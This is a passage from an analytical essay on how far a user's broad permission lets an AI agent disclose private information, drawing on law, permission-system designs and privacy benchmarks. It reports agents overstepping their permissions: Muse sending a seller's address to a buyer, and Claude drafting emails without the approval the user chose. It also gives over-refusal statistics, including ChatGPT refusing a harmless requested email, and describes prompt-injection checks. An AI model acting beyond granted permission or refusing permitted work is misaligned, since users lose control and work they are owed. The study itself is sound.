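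The harder problem is how an agent should find out that its user is unusual. Manson's principle that people should make known any departure from the shared background seems right. A user who wants the manager to know can tell the agent so in one sentence. A broad permission such as "handle my email" doesn't reveal such a preference, since people with quite different preferences would all choose it. The agent could instead learn a user's habits from past messages, but habits depend on context too. If a user has told six friends about a job search, that shows how she talks to friends and isn't evidence of what her manager may know.

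## How the law reads open-ended permissions

Courts were deciding what broad permissions to lawyers, brokers and relatives covered long before AI agents existed. Their decisions are useful evidence about Robb's complaint because judges reached them in real disputes, after hearing both sides. They do not settle whether Muse wronged him, because legal rules must also be predictable and fair to outsiders, and so may bind people to things they never really agreed to. Most of the relevant rules are American and would not govern a sale in Toronto, but Robb's case is still a good test of them.

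### What a representative may assume

In agency law, one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act on their behalf and under their control. This section calls a human agent a "representative" to avoid confusion with AI agents. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the rules that American courts apply in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Under those rules, a representative has actual authority to do something if, at the time, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it done.

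A principal's unstated expectation limits this authority only if the representative knows of it or should have guessed it. The test is therefore closer to Dougherty's evidential account of scope than to the intention account. It also applies separately to each act, and authority ends once the representative should realize from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If a friend went into hiding at Robb's flat and a human assistant knew about it, the assistant's authority to give buyers the address would end even if Robb said nothing.

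An agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to what the principal wants to achieve. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a driver delivering a parcel across the country, who may buy fuel on the principal's behalf. An auctioneer who agrees to sell someone's painted figurines may accept bids. But a representative sent to buy rare books may not sign a contract that also sends the principal's old claims about being bullied at school to arbitration, a private alternative to court. In a 2018 case, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form had no authority to do so.

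Incidental authority can still be broad. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on them. The court held the homeowners to those terms, including an arbitration clause, though they had never seen them. Unlike the clause about bullying, the arbitration clause concerned the goods the roofers had been hired to buy.

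The auctioneer example supports Meta's position more than most of the philosophy of consent does. Robb had given Muse the job of selling the keyboard, and someone with that job can often agree a price and tell the buyer where to collect. But the permission prompt was about messages, and a receptionist who answers calls about a house has no authority to sell it. Agency law doesn't clearly favour either side, but it gives more weight to the task than to the wording of the prompt.

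Representatives also have a duty not to use or pass on the principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. A broker who sells a client's plans to a competitor breaches this duty. Muse's message to Usman probably does not breach it, because Muse sent the address to complete Robb's own sale. The email that told John's manager about his job search was likewise meant to serve John. Both disclosures were clumsy, but the duty is aimed at disloyalty. The duty would matter more if the company that runs an agent used information from people's inboxes to sell advertising.

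A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The representative must act in good faith, and must disclose the material facts unless the principal already knows them or doesn't wish to know them. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so the law accepts specific and broad consent but not blanket consent.

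The principal can revoke a representative's ordinary authority at any time, but the revocation takes effect only when the representative has notice of it. Dougherty, by contrast, thinks consent can end without the other party registering the change. In the test with Robb's five friends, this difference matters only if typing an instruction to Muse doesn't count as notifying Meta. It surely should count, since Meta invites users to give instructions that way.

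### Acts too serious to infer

A power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to manage another's affairs, for instance during an illness or a year abroad, is probably the closest legal equivalent to connecting every account to an AI agent. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many American states have adopted, lets the signer, or principal, grant general authority "to do all acts that a principal could do". However, this general grant does not cover certain acts unless the document expressly authorises them. These acts include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive a pension or insurance payment, and passing the authority on to someone else.

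The drafters say in their official comment that these acts put the signer's property and estate plan at risk, so nobody should infer authority for them from a general grant. They don't regard the acts as improper. A grandmother may well want her yearly gifts to continue after she falls ill. But most people who sign a general grant are probably thinking about bills and repairs, and a gift may be impossible to recover. Requiring express words protects signers who never thought about gifts, and the grandmother can still authorize hers by adding one line.

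Disclosing private information is not on the list, and a general grant normally lets the representative read the signer's mail and communicate electronically on their behalf. The drafters were concerned with protecting people's estates rather than their privacy. Their reasoning still applies to AI agents, because an address disclosed to a stranger is at least as hard to take back as a gift. A comparable list for AI agents might include health, a home address and plans to leave a job.

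Such a list would be harder to write than the one in the Act. A gift reduces the signer's estate whoever receives it, but an address that is safe to give a confirmed buyer is dangerous to give a violent former partner. An express grant for "sharing my address" would therefore cover too much unless it also named the recipients.

### Waiving a lawyer's loyalty in advance

Lawyers may not act against their own clients, even in unrelated matters, unless the clients consent. A small job for one client can keep a large firm out of a lucrative case against it, so large firms ask new clients to waive conflicts of interest in advance, before anyone knows who the other client will be. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, a model for the states' own rules, the client's consent must be informed and confirmed in writing. Even with consent, a lawyer may not represent two clients when one is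 making a claim against the other in the same case.

The American Bar Association added a comment on future conflicts in 2002, according to the ABA Journal's *Looking Ahead*. Under the comment, as quoted in *Beware Open Ended Advance Waivers*, a client's consent is ordinarily effective for a type of conflict the client already knows about, but "general and open-ended" consent is ordinarily ineffective because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. Such consent is more likely to be effective if the client is experienced, particularly if another lawyer advises the client and the waiver covers only conflicts unrelated to the current work.

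This latitude makes sense if understanding is what matters. A corporation that hires twenty law firms a year knows how a conflict of interest can hurt it. Most users of AI agents have no comparable experience. Someone who has sold furniture through an agent for a year is better placed than Robb was to give it open-ended permission to sell things, but has learned little about what the agent might write to an employer.

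The Supreme Court of California considered an open-ended waiver in *Sheppard, Mullin, Richter & Hampton, LLP v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2018). In 2010 J-M, a pipe manufacturer, faced a lawsuit on behalf of about 200 public bodies that had bought its pipes, and wanted the law firm Sheppard Mullin to defend it. The firm found in its records that it also did employment work for one of those bodies, the South Tahoe Public Utility District. South Tahoe had signed an advance waiver, so the firm decided that it could take the case, and told neither client about the other. J-M also signed a waiver, which covered other clients whom the firm might represent "currently or in the future". J-M's general counsel revised parts of the agreement but did not change the waiver.

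South Tahoe found out, and in 2011 a federal court disqualified the firm. By then it had done about 10,000 hours of work for J-M, and more than a million dollars in fees remained unpaid. Its work for South Tahoe over the same period came to about 12 hours, and J-M did not try to show that the conflict had harmed it. The California court still held that the waiver was ineffective and the whole agreement unenforceable, because the firm had known about an existing conflict and had not disclosed it. The waiver's wording did cover that conflict, and J-M was a sophisticated client, but even a sophisticated client can't look through a law firm's list of other clients. (The court left open whether the firm could recover something for the value of its work.)

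The court expressly declined to decide whether a blanket waiver of future conflicts could be valid. Like Markow's plan to study schizophrenia among the Havasupai, the case therefore concerns withheld facts more than unforeseeable ones. It supports Millum and Bromwich's view that withholding a known and relevant fact can invalidate consent. A company often can't predict a particular message from its agent, but it may know from testing that the agent tends to give out addresses before a sale is agreed. By analogy, a warning that the agent "may share information" would then not be enough. The analogy is imperfect because technology companies don't ordinarily owe their customers the loyalty that lawyers owe their clients.

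### Standard terms and blanket assent

Contract law more readily enforces terms that nobody has read. In 1960, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that customers who sign a standard form specifically agree to the few terms they have negotiated and to the general type of transaction. In his account, they also give "blanket assent" to any other terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undercut what they negotiated. These limits make blanket assent a kind of broad consent. It covers about as much as the household accepted when it signed the removal firm's contract without reading it.

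Section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts turns a similar idea into a rule. Customers who sign a standard form adopt its terms even if they haven't read them. But a term is not part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the customer would not have signed knowing it was there. According to the official commentary, a business may have reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal.

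The rule relies on a guess about what the customer would have said, which is normally a poor guide to what someone has permitted. But the guess can only be used to remove a term, so a company can't use it to invent a permission. If Meta's terms had allowed Muse to send a seller's address to anyone who enquired, Meta would have had good reason to think that many sellers would refuse. The rule would be much less likely to remove a term that allowed Muse to give the address to confirmed buyers.

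In practice, section 211 has helped few customers because courts rarely cite it, and rarely grant relief when they do. Customers more often have to show that a term is unconscionable, which is difficult because courts tend to apply that label only to the harshest terms. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* sets out how courts have since applied contract principles to consumers. Broadly, it makes standard terms easy to adopt and relies on courts to strike out abusive ones.

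### Specific consent in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much stricter about consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given for one or more specific purposes. A company that asks for consent in a longer document must keep the request clearly separate from other matters. Consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. A purpose such as "improving our services" would probably be too vague. "Handling my Marketplace messages" is better, but it is unclear whether that includes giving an address to someone who has not yet bought anything.

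However, consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is that a company needs the data to perform a contract with the person concerned. This might well cover sending the pickup address to a confirmed buyer in a sale the user asked for. So the requirement for specific consent affects many ordinary disclosures less than one might expect.

The rules are tighter for certain sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The company needs explicit consent for specified purposes, or one of a short list of exceptions, and a contract with the user is not enough. One exception allows disclosure to protect the vital interests of someone who is unable to consent, such as a user who has collapsed and needs an ambulance. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stricter rules also apply to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly,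 so they may cover a pregnancy that an agent infers from pharmacy emails. But they don't cover a home address or a plan to change jobs, although disclosing either can do more harm than disclosing someone's religion.

One of the GDPR's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, accepts consent to certain areas of research if the research follows recognised ethical standards. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, read this narrowly in its 2020 guidelines. It said that consent must still be specific, and that researchers who can't fully describe their purposes at the start should ask again as the project advances. The GDPR's allowance, like the broad consent option in America's Common Rule, is for research, so an agent that sells keyboards can't rely on it.

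The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it normally does not apply to a user who tells a restaurant about a friend's nut allergy, but it does apply to the company that provides the agent.

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a law similar to the GDPR, warned in a report on agentic AI that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for recording what agents agree to, notes that the EU's AI Office had issued no technical guidance on consent between autonomous agents. The European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR in November 2025, including some that affect research and AI development, but did not propose dropping the requirement that consent be specific.

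### What a reasonable user would understand

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so American privacy disputes often depend on whether a company's notices told users enough. Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote the opinion in one such case, *Calhoun v. Google, LLC*, for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser without turning on "sync", which saves browsing data to a Google account. Chrome's privacy notice said the browser would not send the personal information it stored to Google unless users turned on sync. The plaintiffs alleged that Google collected their browsing history and identifying data anyway. Google replied that they had agreed to its general privacy policy, which disclosed this kind of collection.

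The trial judge held a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing, with expert testimony, on whether the collection was specific to Chrome. She found that Google received nearly all the same data from other browsers, and concluded that the general policy applied and that the users had consented. The appeals court reversed her decision. It held that she should have asked what a reasonable user would have understood from all the notices together, since ordinary users don't know which data flows are specific to a browser. Google had to prove consent to "the particular conduct, or substantially the same conduct". The court sent the question of whether the users had consented back for trial, if the case could proceed as a class action.

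The decision suggests that an assurance about one setting can limit a much broader permission elsewhere. Facebook had won an earlier case by relying on a general policy, but it had made no promise there that contradicted the policy. Robb's case may fall between these two. Nobody has reported a promise that Muse would check before giving out an address, but Muse does ask before it sends an email or spends money, and a user who knew this might reasonably expect it to ask about an address too. The trial judge's finding about browsers was also a technical answer, like Singleton's "no breach of privacy controls".

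The reasonable user is partly a fiction, because she has the sophistication of the general public but, unlike most of the public, reads the notices. Courts would not necessarily protect users better by relying on surveys of real people instead. Strahilevitz and Kugler found that people thought even vague policies authorised practices they disliked, so companies might win more cases if judges relied on such answers.

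### Agreement and conflict

In these bodies of law, a general permission usually has limits that its words don't state. Several also penalise a party that relies on someone's consent after withholding a fact it knew would matter to that person. The similarity is some evidence for a moral principle, because the rules cover such different relationships. The evidence would be stronger if the rules were more independent, but the American Law Institute wrote several of them, and lawyers readily borrow from one field for another.

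The cases conflict most over whether consent covers what a person didn't know. The homeowners had to accept terms on packages they had never seen, but J-M's signature did not bind it to accept a conflict of interest its lawyers had hidden. Part of the reason is who would lose if a court refused to enforce the permission. The shingle manufacturer had sold its goods to roofers and couldn't easily find out what the homeowners knew, while Sheppard Mullin could have told J-M about South Tahoe in one sentence.

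Agency law accounts for this by separating the representative's authority from the principal's obligations to outsiders. If a principal makes a representative appear to have authority, an outsider who reasonably believes it can hold the principal to the deal, even if the representative had no actual authority. A court could therefore uphold a 10-dollar sale for a buyer like Usman and also find that the seller had never authorised it, so the ruling for the buyer would not be evidence that the seller had consented.

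The bar association's comment and section 211 also conflict over experience. The comment lets experienced clients waive more, while section 211 has courts interpret a standard form the same way for all similar customers, whatever they know. Uniform treatment is practical for a printed form, but an agent's permissions could more easily vary by user, with new users starting on narrower ones.

A user's permission may also fail to bind the other people and companies involved. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that someone entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent, which exercises the user's entitlement and needs none of its own. They report that an early ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the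 platform. Their argument also implies that an agent with only its user's entitlements may not reveal a friend's secret that the user had no right to reveal.

### Whether software can hold a reasonable belief

Actual authority depends on what a representative reasonably believes, and software probably has no beliefs in the relevant sense. Kleinberger's (2011) agency law textbook states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The American Law Institute likewise defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal.

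American law on electronic contracts avoids the problem by treating the program as a tool. Kadaboina points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows a contract formed by someone's "electronic agent" to bind them even if they don't know about it. This works well for a website that takes orders at fixed prices, but it is a poor guide to what the user has permitted. If everything the tool does counts as the user's own act, the tool can never exceed its authority.

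Courts could instead treat the company as the representative. But a company may well deny in its terms that it represents its users, and probably nobody at Meta had any belief about Usman when Muse wrote to him.

It seems better to keep the reasonableness standard and drop the belief requirement. The Restatement's test is already how a reasonable person in the representative's position would interpret the instructions, given the context and the facts they had notice of. A court could ask what a careful human assistant with Robb's instructions, the listing and Usman's messages would have thought Robb wanted, without deciding whether Muse thinks. If an agent is connected to a user's whole inbox, the imagined assistant would know far more about the user than most real assistants do, which makes the standard more demanding.

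A human representative's honest belief helps to excuse a reasonable mistake, because it would be unfair to blame someone who sincerely tried to follow instructions. This reasoning does not apply to software. The company that runs the agent might ask for the same leniency, but whether it deserves any depends on how carefully it designed and tested the agent.

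## How an agent decides what to disclose

A court might compare Muse to a careful human assistant, who would consider everything they knew about the sale together. An AI agent splits this work among separate components. One piece of software records what the user allowed, a language model determines what the task requires and writes the message, and often another program checks the message before it is sent. Any of these components can cause a disclosure the user never agreed to, and fixing one may not fix the others.

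### From a button to a rule

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents, though not Muse. In their account, the user specifies a permission, the system turns it into an internal rule, and the system enforces that rule when the agent acts. A company could instead set one policy for everybody, such as allowing passport details to go only to recognised airlines. But that would obstruct a user who books through a small specialist travel service, and it would not protect a user who never wants the details sent.

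In five of the 21 systems, users can pick from a fixed list such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", much as Robb did. Six let users write permissions in ordinary language. Another five require no input from the user, and a model predicts the right policy from the request and its context.

A fixed choice is quick to make and easy to store exactly, but Robb couldn't have used one to say that buyers should get his address only after he had agreed to a pickup. He could have said so in ordinary language, but a model would usually have had to turn his sentence into a rule, and might have got it wrong. The user never grants a predicted policy, so it is at best an interpretation of something the user did ask for.

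Suppose a selling agent stores "Allow Always" as permission to send Marketplace messages. An unwanted disclosure could then arise in several ways:

| Stage | What happens in the sale | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user chooses "Allow Always" | The prompt doesn't mention addresses |
| Stored rule | The agent may send Marketplace messages | The rule covers more than the user meant |
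| Model's plan | The model infers that the buyer needs to know where to go | The model treats an offer as a settled sale |
| Check | The software compares the message with the rule | The check ignores what the message contains |
| Delivery | The buyer reads the address | Nobody can take it back |

Twelve of the surveyed systems enforce their rules with ordinary code or by asking the user, so the software doesn't have to judge anything. Others use a second language model as the checker. That model may give different results for the same message, and an attacker may be able to fool it.

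Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. That explanation deserves little weight, for the same reason as Muse's, but the log is good evidence. The user had chosen to be asked, and the software relied on a model's guess instead, although an unsent draft discloses nothing to anyone else.

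In chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option for some personal accounts, so the product may have changed since the test, or the test account may not have qualified. The option isn't available for actions that need additional safety review, and a saved approval doesn't override the product's safety protections.

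Withdrawing a permission was often difficult. If a user let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, the session still had that permission when the user reopened it later. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from a user's decision to allow or deny an action, but the user can't undo that learning. In such a system, the agent can keep disclosing information based on one decision after the user has changed their mind, as may have happened when Robb tested Muse with his five friends.

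### What Sentinel can and cannot catch

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how Meta designed Muse on the assumption that it would make mistakes and that attackers would try to mislead it. Muse works in an isolated part of its virtual machine and does not see the user's real credentials. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Every interaction with the outside world passes through Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who finds a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

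According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises whatever is leaving the virtual machine. If none does, it asks the user. This protects well against an agent that attempts something nobody has allowed, such as a payment prompted by a malicious email. It helps much less when the user has given permission that is too broad.

If the policy in Robb's case simply allowed Muse to reply in his Marketplace conversations, it would have covered "Yes, it's available", an acceptance of 10 dollars, a street address and "Yep I'm here!" Sentinel would have let all four through while working correctly. Muse would not have needed to override it, so making Sentinel harder to bypass would not have kept the address private.

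The standing permission may have been more specific than that. If it covered a reply template containing the address, as EconoTimes reports, then it did address content, and the failure was in what the prompt showed Robb. But a template doesn't easily explain "Yep I'm here!", a reply to a buyer standing at the door, so the permission probably also let Muse write some messages freely.

Axios reports that Meta designed Muse to ask before more sensitive actions and to proceed with lower-risk tasks the user had already authorised. To tell a sensitive Marketplace reply from a harmless one, the software has to consider the message's content, who will read it and the conversation so far. This check need not expose the message to anyone new, since Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, according to Meta's description in Gear Live.

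UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides, sets a much stricter rule: "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." Under this rule, "Allow Always" could not cover the address at all. That strictness makes sense for an agent with access to a company's live database, which one wrong command can erase. In a keyboard sale, it would rule out broad consent and require the seller to approve every reply. The slides also advise developers to recheck an action's preconditions just before carrying it out, which is easier to adopt. A selling agent could check that the seller has agreed to a pickup before it sends the address, and still answer other questions without asking.

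### Limiting what the agent can reach

Many apps connect to a user's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets the user approve a list of permissions, called "scopes", without handing over a password. The app receives a digital token that records the approval. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that this arrangement suits agents badly because the token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change, and because agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

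Ibrahim and Li propose limiting the resources an agent can use, with rules such as "allow agent to edit proposals but not budgets". A permission could also carry conditions, such as a ten-second expiry or a requirement that the agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network. If an agent passes part of a task to another agent, the permission must become narrower at each step. For example, a selling agent that asks a route-planning agent how long a buyer's drive will take could share only two postcodes.

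Limiting an agent's access is attractive because the agent can't disclose what it can't read. An agent that arranges John's meetings needs to know when he is free, but not why he is busy. If the agent could see only free and busy times, it could not tell his manager about his job search. Robb's address could likewise have been withheld from Muse until he approved a pickup.

Limiting what an agent can read works less well when the task requires the sensitive fact. Once an agent has the address to give to one buyer, the limit doesn't stop it from telling another. Some of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed therefore label data as private or public and track where it goes. The software may send public data to a private tool, but not private data to a public one. If the address were labeled private and Marketplace messages public, the software would block the disclosure to Usman.

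It would also block the same disclosure to a buyer Robb had approved, unless someone wrote an exception. Two labels are too few to express most people's wishes about an address. Users of these systems can often label their own request but not the outside data or tools. The labels would have to carry over to conclusions, so that a pregnancy inferred from private pharmacy emails would be private too.

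### Requiring more confidence for riskier actions

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, instead vary how sure an agent must be before it acts. An agent's "delegation envelope" is their term for the set of actions it may take without asking. In one of their examples, an agent may rebook an employee's trip by itself only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200 dollars. Within those limits it may hold a fare and draft a notification, but it still needs approval to buy the ticket.

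One scheme breaks each action into the operation, its object, its content, who acts, the tool and the time. This explains why an agent may be allowed to draft a sentence but not to send it. The scheme has no separate element for the recipient of a disclosure or for the person the information is about, so a developer who used it for an agent like Muse would have to add both.

An authorised action must meet four requirements. It must be what the user asked for (σ), rest on acceptable evidence (ε), follow a permitted method (π) and fall within the agent's authority (ι). Since an agent can rarely be certain of all four, Armesto and Kolb define an envelope in terms of probability. Without the subscripts for time, it is:

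D = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a)) }

*A* is the set of available actions, *h* is the history so far, and *K* is the written specification of the task. *R(a)* measures how serious an action is, and α converts that seriousness into the confidence the agent needs, which never falls as seriousness rises. The envelope *D* contains every action for which the agent is confident enough, given the action's seriousness, that all four requirements hold.

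In the following invented example, seriousness runs from 0 to 10 and the required confidence is 0.60 + 0.04 × *R*:

| Message | Seriousness | Confidence needed | Agent's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's still available" | 1 | 0.64 | 0.99 | Send |
| "10 dollars is fine" | 4 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Ask |
| Address, before the seller approves a pickup | 9 | 0.96 | 0.63 | Ask |
| Address, after the seller approves it | 9 | 0.96 | 0.97 | Send |

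The figure of 0.63 combines four judgements. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that sending the address is part of the task, 98 percent sure that the address is correct, 97 percent sure that Marketplace is a permitted way to send it, and only 70 percent sure that it has the authority. If these are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.70, or about 0.63. An agent that was 98 percent sure on each point would reach only 0.92 and still have to ask, so a high threshold can make an agent ask often.

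Armesto and Kolb also point out that an agent may be allowed to take each of several steps but not all of them together. A company might let the same person draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. A selling agent might properly tell a buyer the address on Monday and mention on Tuesday that the seller is away until the weekend, but a stranger who saw both messages would know when the flat is empty. A checker that examines messages one at a time would miss this, so the envelope needs rules for whole sequences.

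Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and the formula is only as reliable as its inputs. A model that mistakes an accepted offer for a settled sale might put the probability that it is authorized at 99 percent. Someone must also decide how serious each disclosure is, which may depend on facts the agent lacks, such as whether a friend is hiding at the address. They also use "authorized" to mean allowed under an explicit policy, and that policy may be a bad one. If Meta's policy counts every reply as authorized, an agent can be completely confident that it is authorized to send an address the user never agreed to share.

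The envelope still improves on a standing permission for a whole kind of action, because it lets the agent answer routine questions freely but stop before disclosing the address. It also separates how likely the agent is to be right from how much harm it would do if it were wrong, which are easy to confuse.

### How well models judge disclosures

These designs often rely on a language model to recognise an inappropriate disclosure. Shao and colleagues, who devised the email about John's job search, created the PrivacyLens benchmark to test whether models can do this. It contains 493 cases, each specified by the five parameters of contextual integrity. Researchers can ask a model whether a disclosure would be acceptable, or have it carry out a task as an agent and check whether its final message reveals the sensitive fact. The leakage rate is the share of final messages that reveal it.

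In all 493 original cases the disclosure is inappropriate, so an agent that never disclosed anything would get a perfect score. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, corrected for this by pairing each case with a similar one in which sharing was appropriate. They then asked three models from early 2025 whether it was okay to share the information. These models are now well out of date, so their scores don't show how current models perform, but the pattern of their mistakes is still instructive.

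When asked a neutral question, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 69 percent of the 493 appropriate disclosures and wrongly refused the other 153 or so. Of the disclosures it approved, 86.5 percent were appropriate and about 53 were not. When the researchers added an instruction to consider privacy norms, wrong approvals fell to about 19, but wrong refusals rose to about 293. The instruction therefore blocked about four appropriate disclosures for each inappropriate one it prevented. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused many more appropriate disclosures under that instruction.

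Yi and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to missing facts. In one case, an insurance agent sends clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark counts this as inappropriate, but Gemini approved it, on the stated assumption that the channel was secure and the company had the usual safeguards. Many people would want to know whether the coworker was working on those clients' policies before calling either answer wrong.

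The researchers looked for assumptions of this kind in the models' explanations and wrote extra details to replace them. These details helped considerably, while neutral ones, such as an award someone once won, hardly helped. On the PrivacyLens cases, facts about consent helped all three models most. The researchers also labelled cases themselves, and they stopped disagreeing about the appropriate ones once the description made clear that the person concerned had consented.

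The experiment probably overstates how much an agent would gain from asking its user. The model that wrote the extra details had the correct answer and made the details support it. For an appropriate disclosure, it might add a sentence saying that the person had agreed. A real user's answer can be vague or contradict the correct one. The experiment shows that models can use a clear fact about consent, but "Allow Always" doesn't provide one because it leaves unclear what the user meant to allow.

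### Checking messages and training models

A developer can also add a privacy check to an existing agent. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes one such check, PrivacyChecker. The model uses the same five parameters as PrivacyLens to describe each piece of information it is about to share, then decides whether to share it, following any extra guidelines such as "keep phone number private". In Microsoft's example, an agent keeps a résumé in an email and removes a Social Security number.

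On PrivacyLens, the check reduced leakage from 33 to 8 percent for GPT-4o and from 36 to 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both older models. Microsoft then converted the cases into live tasks, in which agents used real tools such as Gmail and emailed one another. These tests used OpenAI's o3, also an older model. The baseline agent was already instructed to maintain "the highest level of discretion and security".

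| Setting | Leakage with the general instruction | Leakage with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, static test | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live test | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, static test | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live test | 28.6% | 16.7% |

With only the general instruction, the agent leaked more when it had to act, which is a reason to distrust tests that only ask a model for its opinion. PrivacyChecker held up better in live use, but it still let through a leak in about one of every six cases with three tools, fewer tools than an agent connected to an inbox, a calendar, a payment card and a smart home has.

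PrivacyChecker might well have approved the message to Usman, who looked like a confirmed buyer. To catch the problem, it would also have needed to check who had accepted his offer and on what authority.

Microsoft also tried to build this judgement into the models themselves. Prompting a model to reason about which facts a task needed often reduced leakage, but it could also make the model withhold too much. With Mistral-7B, a small model, leakage fell from 47.9 to 28.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3.

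The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for completing a task with only appropriate information and penalising it for improper disclosures. About 700 examples were enough for Mistral to recover its helpfulness (1.84) and keep most of its privacy improvement (31.1 percent leakage). Two Qwen models leaked even less after this training than with the reasoning prompt alone.

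Training barely changed the leakage rate of a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 18.2 percent to 18.5 percent. Before training, it had the lowest leakage and the lowest helpfulness of the four. It may have leaked less mainly because it did less of the work, so leakage rates mean little without a measure of whether the agent finished the task.

### Good norms and this user's permission

The correct answers in these benchmarks come from researchers' views about what is normally appropriate. A model that matches them will often interpret a user's vague permission correctly, because ordinary norms help to clarify what the user meant. But its score can't show that a particular user consented to a particular disclosure, because the test contains no information about that user.

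Suppose nine in ten sellers are happy for an agent to send their address as soon as it accepts an offer, so the benchmark labels that disclosure appropriate. An agent that always sends the address is marked correct every time, but among 1,000 real sellers it would send 100 addresses against the sellers' wishes. More training on the same labels would only make the agent override those 100 people more consistently.

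Some developers will respond by making agents more cautious, but an agent can also fail its user by withholding information. If it doesn't tell a restaurant about the user's nut allergy, the restaurant may serve a dish containing nuts. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email worded like a prompt injection, and it refused on safety grounds even though they had made the request themselves. An agent that withholds a fact its user wanted sent stays within their consent but fails to do what they asked.

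Withholding a fact unnecessarily is rarely as bad as leaking one. A seller can usually send a withheld address a few minutes later, but can't take back one that a stranger has read. That can justify four unnecessary refusals to prevent one leak of a home address, but hardly to prevent one leak of a keyboard's colour. A general instruction to be careful makes the agent equally cautious about both, which is a good reason to raise the threshold only for serious disclosures, as Armesto and Kolb suggest.

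A test of consent would have to vary the user as well as the situation. Researchers could give an agent the same keyboard, buyer and offer, but have it act for three different sellers. One lets the agent send the address to anyone who accepts the price, another wants to approve each pickup, and the third gave permission to share the address yesterday but withdrew it this morning. The correct message would differ for each seller, so an agent that had learned only what most people find acceptable would get at least one wrong.

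## Asking the user again before a disclosure

An agent that can't tell which kind of seller it works for could ask the seller. With runtime approval, the agent requests the user's permission just before it acts, so the user gives specific consent to one disclosure. Robb wanted this after the failed sale, when he told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. Whether runtime approval works depends on how people answer such requests.

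### What the user knows by then

On the Saturday evening, Muse could have asked, "Send your street address to Usman, who offers 10 dollars and wants to collect the keyboard?" That question specifies the recipient, the content and the purpose, which "Allow Always" did not. If Robb had read the question and said yes, he would have permitted the disclosure under the intention, communication and evidential accounts of scope.

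The main merit of an approval like this is that it covers only one message to one buyer. If the agent adds a line saying that the seller is away until Sunday, the seller has not approved that line. The software therefore has to send exactly what the seller saw or ask again.

Asking again means the agent has to wait for an answer. If the user is selling something and is in a cinema when the agent asks, the buyer may go elsewhere. The agent still can't treat silence as consent, so it must not disclose the information unless the user says yes. Asking the user also doesn't get consent from anyone else the disclosure could affect, such as a friend hiding at the address. The most common drawback is that the question interrupts the user.

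### How programmers answer their agents

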